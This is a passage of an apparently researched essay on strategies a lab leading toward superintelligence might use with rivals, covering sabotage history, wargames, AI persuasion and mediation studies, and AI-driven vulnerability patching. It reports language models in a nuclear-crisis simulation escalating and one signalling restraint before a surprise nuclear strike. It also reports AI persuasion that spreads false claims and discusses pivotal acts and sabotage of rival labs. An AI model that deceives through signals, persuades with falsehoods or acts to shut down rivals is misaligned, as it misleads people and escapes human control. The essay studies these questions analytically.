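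People also disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran. American officials told the journalist David Sanger that it had set Iran back by a year and a half to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), pointed out that Iran's ability to enrich uranium grew while the worm was supposedly doing damage, and suggested that the attack helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. It isn't clear that Stuxnet made Iran work harder, because Iran had planned a large expansion anyway. There is better evidence that sabotage had this effect in April 2021, when someone sabotaged Natanz again and Iran announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than ever before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites openly.

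Past sabotage offers mixed support at best for Hendrycks's scheme of deterrence, and even less for the hope of shutting a lab down with a single act. Stuxnet shows that an attacker can do serious physical damage without killing anybody or provoking a war. But neither Stuxnet nor Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor removed the engineers or their government's motives. An attacker with a superintelligence could repeat the sabotage each time the target recovered, which Israel couldn't easily do, but that would require a permanent campaign. Iraq's response suggests that the target would use the time between attacks to hide its work.

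### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower tried sharing the benefits of nuclear technology. In December 1953 he proposed to the UN that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful use around the world. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised not to make weapons with them.

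The offer was partly self-interested. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that America could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. If a lab with a superintelligence offered to share cures or software, a rival could reasonably suspect it of the same calculation, since even a real gift could leave the lab further ahead.

The programme's record on proliferation is mixed. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. Both suppliers had understood that the reactor was for peaceful purposes, and India called the explosion peaceful. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller disagreed,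 at least about nuclear power. His *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because the programmes attract attention and give countries more to lose from sanctions.

Japan and South Korea have large civilian nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, yet there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American security guarantees and pressure on allies also helped limit the spread of weapons, so Atoms for Peace can't explain all of the difference. But countries that depend on foreign fuel and expertise risk losing them if they break their promise to use them peacefully.

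Reactors make plutonium as well as electricity, so a leader that wants to share benefits safely would do better to start with things that are hard to turn into weapons, such as vaccines or proofs that a program is secure. Powerful AI models are much more like reactors than like vaccines. A leader that gives a copy to every rival and relies on them to use it for medicine is making the same bargain that India found a way around.

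### Games about governments that are falling behind

History has no example of a race to superintelligence, so researchers have used games to simulate one. The tabletop game *Intelligence Rising* began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session, in which four teams play the leading technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. The companies compete to develop "radically transformative AI", the governments try to steer or stop them, and facilitators decide what follows from each team's choices.

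The developers drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years. A race usually began between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the developers told Axios that they had become more concerned about this. Players arrived on their own at the preventive attack that Fearon and Powell derived mathematically. But "sometimes" doesn't specify how often this happened, and the conclusions come from facilitators' experience of games that changed over the years, not from a controlled experiment. Players also know that they face no real retaliation.

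RAND, an American research institute, runs a larger series called *Infinite Potential*. Girven, one of the researchers who run it, counts 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. Each game lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players per game. The players act as senior American officials and advise the president on how to respond.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a game scenario that they ran six times. The players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. The players must decide whether to believe either claim.

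The players' advice depended on how valuable they thought the first AGI would be. Those who expected it to give a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, quick enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind favoured actions that might sacrifice some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

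This is bad news for any pivotal act, because the act is pivotal only if the first superintelligence confers a lasting advantage. A lab that proves it can protect the whole world also proves that this advantage is real, and believing in it made these players aggressive. More encouragingly, the players responded to the danger as well as the advantage. If a leader can convince a rival government that an unsafe AI would kill the rival's citizens too, some of that government's officials may argue for cooperation.

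Players in another RAND scenario had different priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants about a pandemic that started with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players judged that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and kept choosing to build resilience through more medical countermeasures, better detection and closer work with companies. A shutdown seemed to them less practical than the sort of defences quila had in mind. But they were responding to a virus that already existed, which naturally draws attention to medicine.

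The designers of these RAND games write the Chinese government's moves in advance instead of having someone play its role. The results therefore show how American officials and experts might react to a Chinese lead, but not whether an American promise of restraint would calm Beijing, which is what a gentle leader would most need to know.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models can play both sides, and for much longer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

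In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through protests and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and told only the side affected. Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline.

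At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned a smaller nuclear attack or a final warning by GPT-5.2 into full war. Threats seldom worked, and the opponent stepped back after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options.

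| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

*(Wins and losses leave out the games a model played against itself.)*

GPT-5.2's results are the most relevant to a gentle leader. In games without a deadline, it had more nuclear power than its opponents, 57 per cent to 43, and usually signalled restraint and then showed it. Its opponents relied on these signals and took territory from it. Payne concludes that a credible reputation for restraint invited aggression. If the same holds for AI, rivals of a lab known to be harmless might race, steal or sabotage without fear. A lab that plans to protect everyone is less exposed to this than a state defending land, because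 it doesn't need its rivals to fear it, though it still needs them to leave its data centre alone.

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 used the same reputation very differently. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign in the nineteenth, just before time ran out. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced. Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, since each deadline was tied to a scenario with its own story. A rival that watches a lab behave well for years has the same problem as Gemini, because the lab's behaviour before it has a superintelligence may reveal little about its behaviour afterwards.

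In every game that put a rising power against a declining one, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, which is the logic of preventive war. But their instructions for the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, so Claude was partly repeating those instructions when it gave this as a reason to attack.

The high rate of nuclear use is also a reason to doubt that the models behave like governments. Real leaders have gone through many crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne allows that they may have been lucky, but the gap between zero and 95 per cent is still large. He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous for their reputation. The format could also be responsible, because every game had a winner and the models had no voters,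 families or cities to lose.

Such experiments have produced alarming headlines, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries through a border crisis. They write that nobody knows why AI players escalate. Until someone does, Payne's results are better evidence about the danger of asking these models for advice in a crisis than about how Beijing or Washington would treat a lab with a lead.

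All these games also have to make the leader beatable. Payne's two powers had different strengths but moved at the same speed, and either could win. The designers of the human games had to decide beforehand what advanced AI can do, because no player can come up with a plan that only a superintelligence would think of. A real superintelligence might complete months' worth of planning and action while a government was arranging its first meeting. The rival would then have no turn in which to choose between attack and negotiation, so it would have to choose earlier, while the leader was still a laboratory with a promising model.

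## Experiments on persuasion and mediation by AI

A leading AI developer that hopes to win over its rivals has to start while it is still a laboratory, by changing their minds or helping them agree on terms. Researchers have tested whether AI systems far weaker than a superintelligence can do these things with members of the public. In text conversations, AI now persuades strangers better than expert humans do, but most of the effect disappears within a year.

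### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often said that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet emotional needs, which would make the beliefs hard to change with facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the facts used in earlier attempts were not compelling or specific enough. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated.

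The conversations with the AI reduced participants' belief in their conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims true, 0.8 per cent misleading and none false. But most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and the psychologist Robbie Sutton, interviewed for Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, thought the needs behind the beliefs remained.

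In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, formally warned readers about its data. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, posted that September, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The finding therefore looks sound despite the errors in the original data.

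The effect also doesn't seem to depend on one way of running the conversation. *Just the facts* compared eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the AI reduced belief even when participants thought it was human.

A lab warning the world about a new AI would be describing recent events, for which nobody has compiled decades of evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation with 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot, another received a sheet of 15 facts with sources, and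 a control group talked to the AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions (New Atlas, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). The chatbot could counter the theories even while investigators knew little about the events. It told people when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion, which a lab trying to alarm a government might be reluctant to do.

### More facts, and more mistakes

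*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments on politics, with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers used 19 language models to try to persuade participants to adopt positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. They compared participants' agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

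Instructing the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving the AI information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their current opinion, added less than one point. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears an AI that tailors its arguments to a particular minister. But these models had only a few facts about each participant and at most ten exchanges with them. An AI with a minister's emails and months to practise might gain much more from tailoring.

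Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims with help from professional fact-checkers and other AI systems, and found that 81 per cent were accurate. However, the settings that made an AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The researchers estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings.

| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
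| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, the most persuasive AI would make 6 or 7 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about 1, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of 5.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. A model that has to produce one claim after another may run out of good ones.

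Persuasive AI also takes few resources to make. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the replies of a small open-source model. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. A lab with a gentle plan should therefore expect its opponents to have persuasive AI too.

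### Against champion debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts because some people are much more persuasive than the average survey participant. The preprint, first released in June 2026 and since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

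The first three experiments measured agreement with British policy proposals, again from 0 to 100.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they changed opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
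| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

*(The coached debaters' gap is measured against the AI in their own experiment.)*

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The first two experiments had 275 persuaders and didn't include the canvassers. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 was more persuasive than the AI on average. Of the listeners who opposed a policy at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

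The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group vanished. So its advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply, and the experiment offers little evidence that it had special insight into human minds. A government department that can take a week over a letter and have its staff check each claim is much harder to persuade this way.

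In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

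This fading is a serious problem for a plan that relies on changing a government's mind. A parliament might ban dangerous AI projects while the argument still seems convincing, but the ban would have to last after its supporters had largely returned to their old opinions. They might then regret their votes, and Kosoy's rules are meant to prevent such regret. Repeated conversations could sustain the effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research. A law may also outlast its supporters' belief in it, because it can create inspectors, courts and companies that depend on it.

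### What honesty costs a persuader

Kosoy would let an aligned superintelligence use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for valid conclusions. If falsehoods persuade better, a project that follows this rule will lose arguments to less honest rivals. A project could also break the rule by accident, because training an AI only to change minds may make it less accurate even if nobody asks it to lie.

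*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when researchers tell an AI to be accurate. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers didn't include a group with no relevant conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups.

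| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. The instruction made it about two-thirds less effective at spreading them but left it about as good at correcting them. An automatic fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the instruction mostly weakened the AI's ability to persuade people of false claims, which is close to what a supporter of Kosoy's rule would hope for.

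The AI still increased belief in mostly false theories by 4.6 points after the researchers told it to be accurate. Its remaining false claims may explain some of the increase, but an AI can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Kosoy's rule covers this case by requiring the conclusion to be valid too, so somebody has to judge the conclusion as well as the arguments.

Listeners can't be relied on to judge whether arguments are sound. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI's arguments higher when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it corrected one. Listeners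 may be counting reasons instead of weighing them, in which case even valid arguments persuade partly for the bad reason that there are many of them.

The people who build and operate the AI are therefore mainly responsible for its honesty. They can make some difference, as shown by GPT-5.2's almost complete refusal to promote conspiracy theories, but operators who control an AI can also remove its safeguards. Outsiders can check ordinary claims on the web, as the researchers did, but that won't work for a superintelligence's most important claims, which may concern discoveries nobody else has made.

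After the conversations that promoted a theory, another AI conversation that rebutted the false claims brought average belief in the theory below its original level. This gives some support to letting governments bring their own AI advisers, provided those advisers can recognise false claims.

### The Habermas Machine

Persuasion moves people towards a position that somebody has already chosen. A mediator instead looks for one that they can share. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five:

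1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system selects drafts that should have broad support.
3. The members rank the selected drafts and privately criticise the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those too.

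*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses some of the study's data, reports that groups in a virtual citizens' assembly saw four drafts, then four revisions, and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

The whole study involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, trained one member of each to write group statements, and offered that member a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not diplomats, and neither their statements nor the AI's went through a round of criticism. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative, but its ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's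 opinions did not differ significantly between the AI and the human mediators.

Members' criticisms improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, members chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They also preferred it to a revision by a version of the system that hadn't seen their criticisms, so they weren't simply favouring whichever statement came last.

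The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of opinion from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores zero. Scores rose after AI mediation but not when people only exchanged opinions. A citizens' assembly that represented the British population gave similar results. The researchers took the final measurement right after a session of about an hour, so it doesn't show whether the agreement lasted.

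Support for the majority position increased after mediation, which should worry any government that expects to be in the minority. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system's first drafts represented each side roughly in proportion to its size, and that the revised drafts gave minorities more than proportional weight.

Critics have questioned whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that steering a discussion towards consensus can conflict with people's freedom to work things out for themselves, and that Habermas didn't propose doing so. Palomo Hernández adds that designers already take a view of what deliberation is for when they choose an AI mediator's training data, what it maximises and how it combines people's rankings. In treaty talks, a rival would want to inspect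 the choices made by whoever built the mediator.

A foreign ministry might refuse to use an AI mediator at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were judging the idea without having seen an AI mediator's work, but a foreign ministry would probably be more suspicious than they were.

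Each side could instead send its own AI. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Governments with their own representatives wouldn't need to trust the leader's mediator. The representatives could consider far more possible agreements than diplomats, but they couldn't make their governments keep an agreement.

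### From a survey answer to a treaty

The most anyone gave up in these experiments was a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them. But the head of an AI lab who agrees to stop may lose a company, and a government may lose a military advantage. Both have advisers who are paid to find weaknesses in the other side's case, and both can refuse to talk. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had volunteered for a paid survey, and the researchers doubted that people would readily hold such long conversations elsewhere.

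Suppose officials were nevertheless as easy to persuade as those listeners, and each opponent had an independent 48 per cent chance of changing sides. An AI would then have a 46 per cent chance of winning over at least three of five opposed legislators, but only a 2.5 per cent chance of winning over all five heads of rival labs. A plan that needs everyone's consent would therefore require far more effective persuasion than these experiments found.

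A superintelligence might be able to persuade anybody of anything. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive. But that estimate assumes the same trend continues, and it doesn't account for what a much more intelligent system might discover about people. If one could persuade anybody of anything, governments would have good reason to keep their officials away from it.

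Mediation has a narrower but more promising use. A mediator that hears from each side privately could find terms acceptable to both without revealing either side's limits, though each would be tempted to lie to the mediator too. Such mediation could prevent some of the misjudgements that Fearon blamed for wars, but it would do little to assure others that a growing power will keep its promises. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union understood the Baruch Plan well enough, and better wording would not have made America's promise easier to trust.

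## How AI leads have been used and answered in practice

Since 2025, governments and AI companies have tried small versions of two gentler alternatives. They have used AI to find and repair flaws in other people's software, and they have shown officials what new AI systems can do, which Critch expected would lead outsiders to regulate. None of these systems was a superintelligence. The companies that built them were only months ahead of their rivals, had to obey the law, and couldn't have shut down another lab, so their restraint is poor evidence of how anyone with a decisive lead would behave. The cases are more useful for showing how much protection reaches people when they have to accept it first.

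### Forty-five minutes to write a repair

In August 2025, seven teams competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge with systems built to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs totalling 54 million lines of code. Together, the systems found 54 of the flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some accounts give 77 and 61 per cent, because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent.

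In the final, a repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Health care organisations take an average of 491 days to repair a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to a health research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The 45 minutes and the 491 days probably measure different things. The contest stopped timing when a system submitted a patch (corrected code). A hospital also has to hear about the patch, test it and install it on machines that patients may depend on, so most of the 491 days might remain even if writing the patch took no time.

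The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. DARPA then offered the finalists prizes for working on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more, according to Cybersecurity Dive. All seven teams were to publish their systems for anyone to use, including attackers as well as defenders.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair their programs before attackers had anything similar. The partners included Apple, Amazon and Cisco, which would normally compete for such technology. Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic feared its model would make large cyberattacks more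 likely that year.

Glasswing is a small version of quila's idea, because a leading lab used its advantage to protect other people and left its rivals alone. Companies checking their own code did well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Businesses using a weaker Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Microsoft had made more than 5,100 security fixes that year by November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, and credited AI tools.

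Open-source software was much harder to repair. Anyone may read and reuse it, much of the internet runs on it, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms check some of the suspected flaws, but Anthropic has sent most of its reports to the projects' maintainers without that check, so some may be false alarms. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded how many flaws the company had reported by May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count.

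| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still waiting tripled. Between the two dates, the total number of flaws Anthropic had reported rose by about 21 a day, and the number repaired rose by about three. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at that pace would have needed nearly four years to repair the rest. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs, and *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals leave out many duplicates that the company had previously counted.

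In May, Anthropic said that few flaws had been repaired partly because most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public. By November, those 90 days had passed for everything it had reported in May. Anthropic had also admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. The outside firms that review suspected flaws have a backlog too, and by November they had reviewed only about one in six.

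### Why finding flaws faster can make things worse

A flaw is no more dangerous than before if only its finder knows about it, but other people with similar tools may find it too. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen a number of cases in which an AI tool found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. An attacker could do the same while the maintainer is still working through a pile of reports.

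Releasing the patch creates another danger, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. Google found at least one operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anyone who hasn't installed the patch by then is easier to attack than before it was released.

People still have good reasons to wait before installing patches. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April 2026 Windows security update that could send certain servers into a loop of restarts. Microsoft had to issue further updates to correct it. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Those customers get protection sooner, but they have to trust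 the AI's work. A superintelligence that offered to secure the world's software would ask everyone to make the same choice.

Critics doubt that Glasswing has improved security as much as its launch suggested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is about a third of the number Anthropic gives. He also found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September but only 15 fixes, and pointed out that attackers were using almost none of the flaws Glasswing had found. This last point is weaker, since fixing flaws early is meant to keep attackers from using them.

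In November, Anthropic sent 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. His team confirmed five, all of low severity, he wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the weakness it described. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many problems as vulnerabilities. Some came with patches that were almost right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. His project had asked for this help, and he was considering whether to keep accepting it.

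The backlog of flaws may matter less than its size suggests. According to Hackaday, of roughly 95,000 flaws given public catalogue numbers in 2026, only about 200 had reached the American government's list of flaws attackers are known to use. Defenders could therefore prevent a large part of today's attacks by repairing the right few hundred first. But nobody knows in advance which ones those are, and a more capable attacker could use flaws that today's attackers ignore.

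A superintelligence could presumably check its own findings and write patches that need no correction, which would remove most of the maintainers' work. It could also rewrite whole programs. AI agents have already rewritten curl in Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors, reportedly for $8,600. Stenberg wasn't impressed, estimating that Rust would have prevented only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities his project had confirmed in 2026. During the little over three weeks that the agents worked, curl's developers made about 200 bug fixes that the new version lacks. A rewrite with a mathematical proof might avoid many of the other 67 vulnerabilities, but someone would have to extend the proof every time the program changed.

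### Who got access

In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It favoured organisations that many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. With about 200 partners, Glasswing had reached roughly one in a thousand of those at best. The rest benefit when a partner repairs software that they use, but nobody has checked the code they wrote themselves.

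Important projects could also be left waiting for access. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), under the heading "My (non-) access", Stenberg complained that Anthropic had trickled the model out to a selected few companies. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government raised concerns in May about a model that could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic later allowed its partners to share their findings with regulators and maintainers.

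OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, about a month after Glasswing. The Hacker News (2026) described access as tightly controlled and said organisations had to request a scan or contact the sales team. In June OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to "trusted defenders", and helped to start Patch the Planet, which reports flaws to open-source projects and helps fix them. More than 30 projects joined at first, including curl and Python, according to ITPro. OpenAI extended the programme to more security companies in August, and has offered defenders $1 billion in credits. Outsiders can't compare its results with Glasswing's, because many of the flaws it has found are still confidential.

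There has been less money for the people doing the repairs. The Atlantic Council mentions $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the reports. That is about an eightieth of the value of OpenAI's credits, which pay for more AI rather than more maintainers.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Such a short lead is a problem for any plan based on defence. If Anthropic had given everyone access at once, attackers would have had it too. By restricting access, it chose who would be protected first. The open-source maintainers' backlog alone would take several times longer than the lead to clear. A superintelligence would make their work much faster, but the second developer to have one would also work much faster.

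The programmes could also worry governments outside them. Anthropic knows of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide. A foreign intelligence agency would regard that knowledge as a weapon, whatever Anthropic intended, and might try to steal it.

For each flaw that it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A lab with a superintelligence could use the same method to commit to a plan before revealing it. But if Anthropic kept a flaw for its own use and never published a hash for it, outsiders wouldn't know.

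A patch stays in place even if relations with its supplier worsen, but access to a model can end suddenly. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders who depended on those models would have kept their existing patches but lost the means of making more. A rival offered protection by a leading lab would have to consider that the lab's government might withdraw it.

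### How governments and companies responded

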